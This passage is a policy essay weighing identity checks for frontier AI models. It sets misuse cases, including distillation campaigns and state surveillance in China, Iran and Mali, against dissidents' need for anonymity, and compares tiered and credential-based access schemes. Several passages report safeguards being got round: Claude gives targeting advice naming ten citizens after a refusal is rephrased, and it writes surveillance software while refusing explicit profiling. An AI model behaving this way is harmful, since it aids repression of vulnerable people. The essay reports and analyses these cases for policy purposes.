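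The copying grew anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times as many as the company had reported in February for the other three developers combined. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Supporters of verification want to tie bans to passports because a fraudster can buy phone numbers in bulk. Anthropic now requires identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Resellers might still get enough false or borrowed identities to keep operating.

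### Repressive states use the models too

A repressive government can be an AI provider's customer, though critics of identity checks usually picture it as the party that wants the provider's records. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found and banned users in China, Iran and Mali who were building or running surveillance for the state.

One group of Chinese accounts belonged to people linked to local police and state security. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In a third case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, Claude gave advice and named ten private citizens as targets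 for measures such as coercive questioning. In a separate operation, another Chinese user monitored exiled Uyghur journalists and planned a campaign of mass complaints against them.

The Iranian users were two units, with 16 accounts between them, that Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organization that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other built software to unmask people on messaging services and collect their identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but wrote much of the surveillance software.

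In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to design a system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Officers can use it to produce a file on any phone number without providing a court order. It also flags people who use encryption or a VPN, which is the usual security advice for dissidents.

These governments watched their opponents before they had AI, but a shortage of staff protected people who were not important enough to watch. AI models reduce the labour involved. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence operation against religious groups that once needed many teams of analysts and is now run by a single office with an AI assistant, producing thousands of investigations a month.

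If a provider gives everyone anonymity, the police officer gets the same cover as the reporter, and the provider can't always tell them apart by what they ask. A reporter investigating a minister may want a model to gather his public statements, list his associates and work out where he was on certain dates. An officer investigating the reporter may want the same information about her. To distinguish journalism from repression, the provider has to know who is asking and why. This is a better reason for checking identity than any of the hacking cases, where the requests themselves eventually look suspicious.

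However, Anthropic found these users through their requests and account activity, not their passports. Some wrote in the language of internal government reports, and one told Claude that he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. Two of the police and state security cases shared an address belonging to a commercial VPN. Anthropic has to read conversations and link accounts to find such evidence, so this kind of detection depends more on users lacking confidentiality and unlinkability than on knowing their names. Identity checks may also fail to stop government officers, because their government can issue them genuine documents.

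The location rules had not kept these agencies out either. The officers in China and Iran were breaking the same rule that shuts out ordinary citizens there. In Mali the ban came too late, because the intelligence service was already running the finished system on its own computers with a different model.

Opponents of a repressive government can misuse models too. Anthropic also banned people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group. They had used Claude to impersonate an activist in live conversations with his contacts, and to sort people inside Iran by age, occupation, politics and arrest history. A provider that exempted dissidents from its checks would have to decide whether to exempt people like these.

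Outsiders cannot check most of what Anthropic reports about these users. The one partial exception is its report that a vendor was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance product, which closely matches a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023.

### Where the evidence is strong and where supporters assume

The evidence that models can be used to do serious damage in hacking and surveillance, and that refusals sometimes fail, is stronger than the evidence that checks belong on the most capable models in particular. Apart from one copying campaign, every case in Anthropic's September report involved its less capable models. The hackers and police officers may not have needed anything better, or safeguards may have kept them away from the top models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable,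 and its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. In that case, better filters prevented the kind of misuse that supporters expect identity checks to prevent.

The espionage and copying cases also show that misuse can go unnoticed when it is spread across many requests. This is a reason to link a user's requests, but a provider can do that with a lasting pseudonym. The case for requiring a legal name rests more on bans and deterrence. The record shows that bans are nearly useless against organized groups when accounts are free, but it is still an assumption that a passport check would make new accounts expensive enough to change that.

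Deterrence is the least supported step in the case for verification. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over twelve months, but such a study cannot count the people who were deterred. A hacker working for a foreign state has little to fear from an American company's records, and someone using stolen access may not appear in them at all. One criminal group used an API key stolen from a victim's account to attack other organizations for about three weeks. Fear of exposure probably works best on people with something to lose and no organization behind them, a description that fits both curious teenagers and reporters.

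The argument also assumes that a person whom a provider turns away cannot get similar help elsewhere. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes attackers' falling costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute warns that open models may not match the latest jumps as quickly. If they do match them as quickly, an identity check on a frontier model delays a determined attacker by a few months, and its value depends on how much defenders can repair in that time.

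## The case for access without giving a name

Supporters of verification hope that fear of exposure will deter attackers, but the same fear may keep reporters from using frontier models. Defenders of anonymous access think this burden is greater than providers admit, and that human rights principles limit when anyone may impose it.

When OpenAI began asking developers for identification in 2025, the Human Rights Foundation objected that the rule "forces political dissidents to choose between access to cutting edge technologies" and keeping their data away from hostile governments. The foundation expected authoritarian regimes to ask OpenAI for user data, often to target dissidents.

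OpenAI's rule applied to its API, which few dissidents use directly, but some privacy tools depend on API access. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* page recommends proxies such as PayPerQ, which mix many people's questions together and pass them to the AI company. If the company requires ID, someone at the proxy has to provide it and take responsibility for whatever its anonymous customers ask.

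The foundation also tells dissidents not to type anything into ChatGPT that they would not want to see in a newspaper. Someone who follows this advice never uploads the leaked memo, whether or not OpenAI knows her name. For her, an ID check matters most when the work can be public but she needs to hide her part in it, as when she builds a website for a banned movement.

### What dissidents do with the models

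According to the foundation, activists use AI models to translate documents, summarise reports, draft campaigns and build websites and apps. Most work in small groups that cannot hire a translator or a programmer. The models also answer technical questions at any hour. A dissident might ask how to encrypt a laptop before crossing a border.

Farida Nabourema, an activist from Togo, used AI to build an online museum about Sylvanus Olympio, the country's only democratically elected president, who was assassinated in a 1963 coup. She described what she wanted in plain language, and the model wrote the code. The site has a biography, quizzes and lesson plans for teachers, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025).

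*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (2026), from the Human Rights Foundation, describes a two-day camp the foundation ran in April 2026, where human rights defenders built websites and set up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails. It also describes Bitchat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth when a government shuts down the internet. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, built Bitchat with AI in a weekend, and millions of people have downloaded it in countries such as Nepal, Uganda and Iran during unrest and blackouts. Dorsey had no need to hide his name when he built the app, so dissidents who have no account with an AI provider can still get some of the benefit of frontier models.

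These cases show that the models are useful to activists but are weaker evidence that activists need anonymity. Nabourema works under her own name, and the camp was for prominent campaigners. People who do need anonymity rarely describe their methods in public. The foundation also funds and promotes such tools, so it has more reason to report successes than failures.

### Which tasks need a frontier model

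The foundation says a smaller model running on the user's own computer is good enough for many tasks. At its April camp, activists built their sites and agents with open-source software that can run on such models. A press release or a simple website probably does not require the best model.

The reporter's ministry documents are a harder case. She reads the language badly, so she may not notice if the model writes that an official ordered a payment when he only approved it. She also needs the model to connect a name on page 12 with a company on page 340. A better model should make fewer such mistakes, any of which could lead her to accuse the wrong person.

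Security work may need a frontier model even more. A flaw in a protest group's messaging app could expose every member, and the models best at finding such flaws are also best at exploiting them. Dissidents may therefore most need a frontier model for the kind of work that gives providers the strongest reason to check identity.

People whom a foreign provider turns away may also end up using a domestic model that their government can censor and monitor. Vladimir Putin has signed a law that favours AI models hosted inside Russia and committed to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #12* warns that the law may push Russians towards models that censor criticism of the government and keep their data within its reach.

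### What a prompt history reveals

A search for "penalty for leaking state documents" could come from a law student or a novelist. Someone who asks a chatbot the same thing often explains why she wants to know. She may paste in the memo, name the official she suspects and ask how to approach him without alarming him. Her next questions show which advice she took. Anyone who obtains the conversation can infer her intentions much more easily, and can have another model summarise a year of such conversations in minutes.

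A search history may still cover more of a person's life, including where she goes and what illnesses she worries about. Someone who uses a chatbot only to convert recipes reveals very little. The difference is greatest for people who use a model to think through a decision.

Providers may also keep these records for longer when the model is more capable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company required customer data for Claude Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, to study jailbreaks and stop attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that this change hurt its relations with customers.

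In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, David Kaye (2015), then the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression, made a related argument about search engines. He pointed out that people now keep their opinions in browsing histories and online files, and that fear of disclosure probably deters them from looking things up. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on such freedoms, lets states limit what people express but never the opinions they hold. Kaye argued that this absolute right to hold an opinion includes the right to form one. Privacy International's *Encryption and Anonymity create "a zone of privacy online"* called this an important way of applying the right to modern life.

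On this view, someone who asks a model whether a strike is justified is exercising a right that no government may limit. Taken literally, this might mean that a state could not require any record of such questions. Kaye wrote only that restrictions on anonymity need to be assessed for interference with opinion. The argument is also weaker when the model does more than provide information, because asking it to write software that breaks into a network is more like hiring a programmer than reading a book.

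### Do people read less when they think they are watched?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, revealing how much internet data the agency collected. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used the leaks to test whether people avoid lawful reading when they believe a government is watching.

Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they drew over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell by roughly a fifth after the leaks, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

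A simple average could confuse a sudden fright with a slow decline that had already begun. Penney therefore fitted a model that separates the two:

views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁·*t* + β₂·after + β₃·(months since the leaks) + error

Here "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the leaks, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. In Penney's first set of results, β₂ was a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. The change in trend was not statistically significant in those results, but Penney concludes from the full analysis that the trend changed lastingly.

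Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests moderate caution. Traffic fell further for the topics these people considered especially private, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). One would expect this if fear of surveillance caused the drop.

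Everyone could hear about Snowden at the same time, so Penney had no unaffected group of readers for comparison. The study used Wikipedia's most popular articles and a set of security articles as partial substitutes. Some of the drop may also be interest returning to normal after earlier news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the leaks, and the May total was above the earlier average.

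Other studies that Penney reviews found smaller or shorter-lived effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and Tor use found that people changed their behaviour right after the leaks but soon went back to their old habits. An experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing publicity changed what people did. In a survey by the writers' organization PEN America, 28% of writers said fear of surveillance had led them to curtail or avoid some online activities, but survey respondents tend to overstate their concern about privacy.

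The evidence makes some chilling effect likely, but its size and duration are uncertain. None of these studies covered users of AI models. A passport check might frighten people more than the Snowden leaks did, because each user must hand over her own passport. It might also deter people less than critics expect, since many already tell chatbots intimate things from accounts in their own names.

Supporters of verification cannot easily dismiss this research, because their argument about deterrence depends on the same fear.

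### When human rights law allows limits on anonymity

The Covenant protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information", which covers asking questions as well as publishing. It does not mention anonymity. Its drafters considered adding the words "anonymity is not permitted" but rejected them, partly because authors might sometimes need the protection. Kaye concluded that a state may restrict anonymity only if the restriction passes the same test as any other limit on expression:

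- **Lawful.** The rule must be public and precise, and must not let officials apply it however they like. A court or other independent body must supervise it.
- **Legitimate aim.** The rule must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
- **Necessary and proportionate.** The rule must be more than merely useful, and no less intrusive measure should be able to do the job. If it burdens many people who pose no threat, the state needs a very strong justification.

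When Kaye presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council, the digital rights group Access Now and other organizations made a joint statement supporting anonymity. They argued that journalists, activists and members of minorities need it to speak freely.

The test binds states, not companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A user can decline a company's contract terms, including a request for a passport, without risking prison. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies do have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, but Kaye left the details for later work. The test can still serve as an ethical standard for a provider's ID check, especially if all the leading providers adopt similar checks and users have no comparable alternative.

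Anthropic publishes its rules but does not explain the "certain circumstances" in which it checks users, so it remains free to choose whom to check. Users who fail the check can appeal only to Anthropic. A state law written this way would probably fail the first part of the test. Preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons is clearly a legitimate aim. Stopping a competitor from copying a model is less clearly one, though a company could say it is protecting its own rights.

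The evidence that identity checks are necessary is mixed. Refusals do fail to stop some misuse, but Anthropic uncovered its most serious published cases by reading requests and linking accounts, without relying on passports. Kaye asks for "a detailed and evidence-based public justification", but Anthropic has not said how many users it has checked. Both companies also refuse the less revealing digital IDs, which makes it harder to argue that a photographed passport is the least intrusive option.

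Whether an identity check is proportionate depends mostly on who has to go through it. Requiring one for advanced help with hacking could well be proportionate, because it would burden few users and address a demonstrated danger, but requiring one of everyone who wants a memo translated would be very hard to defend.

By this standard, Anthropic's phone requirement is more troubling than its passport check, because it applies to every new user and a registered SIM card links the phone number to a legal name. Kaye reported in 2015 that nearly 50 African countries required people to register personal details when activating a SIM card, or were introducing such a rule.

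### The June 2026 order

The US government's order to keep foreigners off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was an act of the state, so Kaye's test applies to it more directly. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

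The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud does not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

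The order is weak on lawfulness because it was unpublished and its legal basis is disputed. Its aim, national security, is legitimate. While the government keeps its reasons secret, it is hard to judge whether the order was necessary. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws, but it had an obvious interest in getting the order lifted.

The clearest problem with the order is its breadth, since it covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted organizations and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. If it could safely make that exception in late June, a narrower order may have been possible from the start. The US government has long held that the Covenant does not bind it in its treatment of people outside its territory, so the reporter probably could not rely on the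 treaty herself.

The order also makes it harder to treat ID checks as a private matter between a company and its customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, told companies to evaluate whether they need controls on their users' nationality. If a provider responds by asking everyone for a passport, the user sees only a change in the company's terms, although the company made it to obey the government. She has no published law to challenge, and the company can tell her she is free to go elsewhere.

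### Anonymity for the people who do the persecuting

Anonymity protects secret police as well as dissidents. Anthropic's cases from China, Iran and Mali make this objection more concrete than it was in 2015. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) describes another case, an AI-driven hacking campaign that targeted Iranians who had documented the government's killing of protesters.

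Kaye accepted that criminals, terrorists and bullies hide behind anonymity. He replied that the police have many other ways to investigate, including wiretaps, location tracking and undercover work, for which they often use anonymity tools themselves. He also wrote that governments had generally failed to identify cases in which restricting anonymity was necessary.

That reply works when the police are trying to protect the victim. It does not help an exile whom the police are hunting, because their wiretaps are part of the danger. A foreign provider that notices and bans the officers may be one of her few protections.

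A better argument for anonymity is that security services can evade ID checks more easily than dissidents can. A security service can use genuine passports, a front company or a model on its own computers. A dissident usually has none of these options, so an ID check may shut her out entirely while only slightly delaying the service.

The Human Rights Foundation wants to correct this imbalance by giving activists more AI tools that no company or government controls. At one of its events, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that competition and falling costs are making AI "fundamentally pro-democracy", because ordinary people gain tools that only companies and governments used to have. This seems too optimistic, since governments can use the cheaper models too and have far more people to use them.

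The inequality is a good reason not to demand legal names, but a weaker reason to make every request unlinkable, since Anthropic had to link requests to catch the Chinese officers. Lasting pseudonyms would have let Anthropic do this, but a single mistake could connect the reporter to every request made under the pseudonym.

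## Compromise positions and the questions that decide between them

A reporter who wants a memo translated and a hacker who wants to break into a bank make very different requests, so a provider need not treat them alike. One compromise requires identity checks only for dangerous capabilities. Another lets users prove they are eligible without giving a name. Under a third, a newsroom, human-rights group or university vouches for people it knows.

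### Verify only for dangerous capabilities

Under tiered access, everyone gets a restricted version of a model and verified users get a less restricted one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a strict form, with different models at each level. Anyone could use a deliberately limited model anonymously. Stronger models would require registration and identification, and only vetted organizations could use frontier models. The reporter would lose access to the models that make the fewest translation mistakes.

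OpenAI instead restricts what people can do with the same model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability, but OpenAI released it broadly with stronger safeguards. An unverified reporter can therefore use Astra for her memo, but it will refuse many requests about breaking into computers.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out the principle that more powerful or permissive capabilities require stronger vetting. The company's main argument is that refusing everyone hurts the people who repair software. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, and wants to automate them over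 time.

An identity check limited to help with hacking would spare most at-risk users, meaning legitimate users whom a government or other powerful party would punish for what they ask or write. Someone who refused to show a passport would lose only that help. This comes much closer to Kaye's proportionality standard than a check on every user.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security work, while a few organizations got more permissive models. In April the company announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

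OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access allowed in May. A user asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. If the user was unverified, GPT-5.5 declined but offered to write a scanner for affected versions or rules for spotting attacks in server logs. If the user was verified, it wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked to try the attack on a live website, only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a special model, went ahead.

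In August OpenAI reorganized the program under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. By late 2026 they worked as follows, according to OpenAI:

| | Who may apply | Main uses | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults applying as individuals, companies, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, assessing reported flaws, testing patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models |
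| Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises, not individuals | Advanced security testing, research into new flaws | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and special Cyber models |

For the most dangerous requests, moving from Blue to Red adds much more access than moving from Standard to Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is still useful because it removes an outer layer of filters that can block ordinary defensive work. But an individual who hands over a passport gets almost none of the help that OpenAI considers most dangerous, because only organizations can apply for Red.

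Approval also does not include zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. A verified individual should therefore expect OpenAI to hold their name along with their prompts and answers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a similar structure. Individuals on a paid plan who pass an identity check can apply for the lowest of three tiers, Defense Access. Only organizations can apply for the two higher tiers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the top one. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program except organizations with an exemption. For biology, OpenAI requires an organizational affiliation even at the first step, along with a research purpose that fits the institution's mission (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

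This compromise depends on whether the provider can separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. The consultant in Mali built his surveillance system with fairly ordinary programming, and the Chinese police officers mostly wanted reports, so a check on hacking tools might have missed them all. The provider also has to examine requests to sort them, so even users who never face the check lose some confidentiality. Finally, the compromise requires that unverified users can't easily bypass the refusals, and Astra's 8.5% failure rate on jailbreak tests leaves that in some doubt.

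The providers do not fully follow the principle themselves, since both may also ask for ID from people who want no help with hacking.

### How an independent spyware researcher would fare

Activists and journalists need security help more than most people. Woolbright, Funk and Bennett report in *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo* that attackers tried to exploit flaws in civil society groups' websites at more than seven times the rate for other Cloudflare customers. Journalists in exile faced a rate of malicious traffic nearly four times that of journalism organizations overall.

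Suppose a researcher working alone examines activists' phones for spyware. He takes apart a suspicious file, works out which flaw in the phone it exploited, reports the flaw to the phone's maker and tries to trace the servers that received the stolen data.

Without verification, he can have a model review his own code or explain a published report, but he may have trouble once he uploads the spyware itself. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that safety filters may interrupt malware analysis, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

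Daybreak Blue covers malware analysis, so he could apply for it. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that is hard to copy. Daybreak is not available in every region, and support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The key is a sensible precaution for someone spyware companies want to hack, but if the police took all his keys and recovery codes, he could lose the account permanently.

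With Blue, he would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. He would also have trouble reproducing the attack, which he might need to do to convince the phone's maker that the flaw is real. That work falls under Red, which he cannot apply for as an individual. OpenAI says it may make exceptions for some individuals, but it offers no way to request one.

A spyware company, by contrast, is a registered business and can at least apply, though it would probably be rejected if the reviewers understood what it sells. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. However, it also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. These concerns are reasonable, but they count against a human-rights lab in a repressive country because of its government's behaviour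 rather than its own.

Red would not help with the spyware company's servers, because Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. An activist can give permission for her phone, but the company won't give permission for its servers. The rule is hard to fault, since any hacker could claim that his target was a spyware server.

The researcher's best option may be to join an organization. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites nonprofits to apply for subsidized access but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's second tier requires background checks and devices that the organization controls. A small testing firm without recognized accreditation also needs at least two testers with professional certificates and a business registration at least a year old. Two volunteers who examine phones for a banned movement could be highly skilled and meet none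 of these conditions.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) supports verified access partly because a fully closed model makes defence depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". Verified access reduces that dependence for large security teams, but a lone researcher still depends on the vendor's decisions for the work where a frontier model would help most.

### Prove eligibility instead of giving a name

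Some rules, such as those on age or country, depend on a fact about the user rather than the user's identity. If users prove only that fact, the provider has no names to leak in a breach or hand over to a government.

University libraries already do something close to this. Under a standard from REFEDS (2023), a body that coordinates university login networks, a university confirms that someone has signed in and shares only its own identity and the person's affiliation with it. InCommon (2024), a US login network, lists access to online journals as a common use. The publisher learns that the reader belongs to a subscribing university but not who the reader is.

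*πCreds* (2026) would extend the idea to facts that no standard certificate covers. An AI model running in protected hardware reads documents from the user's online accounts, such as a bank or hospital portal, and issues a credential that reveals only the conclusion. In principle, the spyware researcher could use one to prove, without revealing his identity, that he had reported ten flaws to phone makers.

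Proving a fact about a user helps only if that fact bears on whether they should have access. REFEDS warns that services often treat affiliation as proof of permission, which "inevitably denies access to authorized users and permits access to unauthorized users". No credential can prove good intentions, and *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to giving scientists special access. A passport doesn't prove intent either, so this weakness is not a reason to prefer identifying users by name.

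A credential can also reveal too much. If the reporter proves that she works for an exile newsroom with six staff, anyone who sees the proof can narrow her identity to six people. And the method doesn't help people who don't meet the eligibility rule. A dissident in Tehran, for example, cannot prove that she is in a country Anthropic serves.

Bans are also harder to enforce, because someone with unlinkable credentials might return under a fresh one. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) argues for unlinkable identifiers that come with a proof of legitimacy and can be revoked, though it notes that the real world is more complicated than a list of revoked identifiers allows. Cryptographers have designed systems that try to combine bans with unlinkability, and this compromise depends heavily on how well those systems work.

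### Let institutions vouch for people

A human-rights group can often recognise a genuine activist better than an AI company can, because it may know her colleagues, speak her language and understand why her passport is from an unexpected country. If the group could vouch for her, the company would not need her identity documents.

Cloudflare has used this method since 2014 in Project Galileo, which gives free security services to journalists, human-rights defenders and nonprofits. According to Woolbright in *Nine years of Project Galileo and how the last year has changed it*, the company thought the program would be better and more transparent if others helped choose the recipients, so it recruited 14 outside organizations. There are now 59, and one of them reviews and approves each applicant. The program protects more than 3,400 websites in 120 countries.

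Project Galileo is good evidence that civil society groups will vouch for applicants and keep doing so, mostly as volunteers, but weaker evidence that they could do it for frontier models. Galileo's reviewers can look at an applicant's website, while a private user of a model may have nothing public to inspect. Their mistakes also do less harm, since it is hard to attack anyone with a service that keeps a website online. A group whose endorsement gave the wrong person access to hacking tools might share the blame for a serious crime, and some groups would refuse to take that risk.

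An AI provider could start by offering pseudonymous accounts through a newsroom. The editor would confirm that each account belonged to one of her reporters, and the provider would know the reporter only by a lasting pseudonym. If an account were misused, the provider could ban it and complain to the newsroom. The newsroom would have the reporters' real names on file, so this arrangement suits a newsroom in exile better than one within its government's reach.

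OpenAI currently bars organizations with Daybreak access from extending it to outside users, so a human-rights group could not simply pass its access on to the lone researcher. But OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through trusted intermediaries such as security firms, and it could reach activists the same way. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which an approved organization's own staff use Claude for a customer who never prompts the model. A nonprofit approved for this might be able to examine an activist's phone without telling Anthropic whose it was.

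Vouching also leaves out people whom no institution knows. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that offer academics access to frontier AI. In eight or nine of them, counting ambiguous cases, the public terms did not clearly let recipients get from the award to the intended use without an institution. Belonging to a university may not be enough either. In *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, about a family of biology models, OpenAI tells applicants that a university email address does not extend one lab's approval to another. Freelance reporters and members of banned movements have even fewer credentials to offer.

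### A break-even test

A simple sum makes it easier to see where supporters and critics of a check disagree. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a provider with a million users is considering a passport check for all of them. Ten users would do serious harm, and the check would stop 30% of them, or 3 people. Another 10,000 are at-risk users. The check would drive away 40% of these, or 4,000 people, who would each lose 1 unit of benefit. The other 6,000 would comply, but a leak or legal demand would later expose 0.5% of them, or 30 people, who would each lose 100 units.

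The cost to at-risk users is

4,000 × 1 + 30 × 100 = 7,000 units.

The check is worthwhile if the 3 people it stops would have done more than 7,000 units of harm in total, or about 2,333 units each on average. If it stops only 3% of misusers, it stops an average of 0.3 people, and the threshold rises to 7,000 / 0.3, or about 23,333 units per person stopped.

The threshold of 2,333 is high for ordinary chat, because each misuser would have to do as much damage as denying the model to 2,333 dissidents. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam emails might do far less damage than that, especially if he could write them without it. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals could exceed even the higher threshold many times over.

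Restricting the check to dangerous capabilities also reduces the harm it does. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 at-risk users need such capabilities, and that they react to the check as the rest do. Then 80 stay away and, on average, 0.6 of a person is exposed, for a total harm of 140 units.

| Invented case | Misusers stopped | Cost to at-risk users | Harm per stopped misuser needed to break even |
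|---|---|---|---|
| Check on everyone, stops 30% | 3 | 7,000 | 2,333 |
| Check on everyone, stops 3% | 0.3 | 7,000 | 23,333 |
| Check for dangerous capabilities, stops 30% | 3 | 140 | 47 |
| Check for dangerous capabilities, stops 3% | 0.3 | 140 | 467 |

The calculation favours open access to ordinary chat and checks for access to catastrophic capabilities, because the narrower check addresses greater harms and burdens fewer people. The last two rows make the narrower check look somewhat better than it is, because they treat all ten misusers as needing the dangerous capabilities and the spyware researcher as losing no more than someone who wanted help with a press release.

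There is also usually an option between requiring a passport and requiring nothing. Suppose that a check without names drives away 10% of at-risk users, exposes nobody and stops 1 misuser, and that it does 1,000 units of harm. Requiring passports instead would do 6,000 more units of harm and stop 2 more misusers, so it is worthwhile only if those two would each have done more than 3,000 units of harm. This threshold is higher than the original 2,333, and it is the right one to use if a check without names is available.

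### What the sum leaves out

The sum leaves out the other 989,990 users. If each of them loses 0.01 units from the check, through lost time and the risk of a data breach, that adds about 9,900 units, more than the entire loss to at-risk users. Small changes to such a guess can reverse the result.

An average can also mislead when there are only ten misusers. Most of the harm may come from one capable group. If so, a check that stops three careless amateurs prevents very little. The value of a check depends on how much harm the people it stops would have done, minus any harm they go on to do with another model.

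If the benefit is large enough, the cost-benefit calculation justifies exposing thirty journalists to prison, regardless of their rights. Kaye's test would still require checking whether a less intrusive measure could do the job. Anyone who believes that nobody may sacrifice a dissident's safety for other people's security will reject the calculation whatever its result.

Identity checks also help and harm different people. Patients at a hospital spared an attack may live in a rich democracy, while the thirty exposed users are in countries that jail reporters. The provider decides whom to check but bears little of the harm from either an attack or an exposure. It probably also has more to fear from a widely reported attack than from thousands of dissidents who quietly never sign up, which would push it towards checking too many people.

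To replace the invented numbers, one would need to know:

- how many users would do serious harm, and how much of it depends on a frontier model;
- what share of them the check stops, after counting those who borrow an identity or go elsewhere;
- how many at-risk users there are, and how many stay away or have no acceptable document;
- how often identity records reach someone who uses them against the user, and what happens then;
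- how much misuse a provider can stop without names;
- how good the alternatives are for someone who is turned away.

If good alternatives are available, a reporter who is denied anonymous access loses less, but turning away a hacker also prevents less harm.

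## Does checking identity stop determined misusers?

The value of an identity check depends heavily on how many misusers it stops, and there is little direct evidence on this for AI. Banks offer a comparison, because governments have made them check their customers for decades and criminals have had that long to find ways around the checks. These checks help the police build cases and make crime more expensive, but criminals still keep nearly all their money, and nobody has clearly shown that the checks reduce the crimes that produce it.

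### How a bank checks its customers

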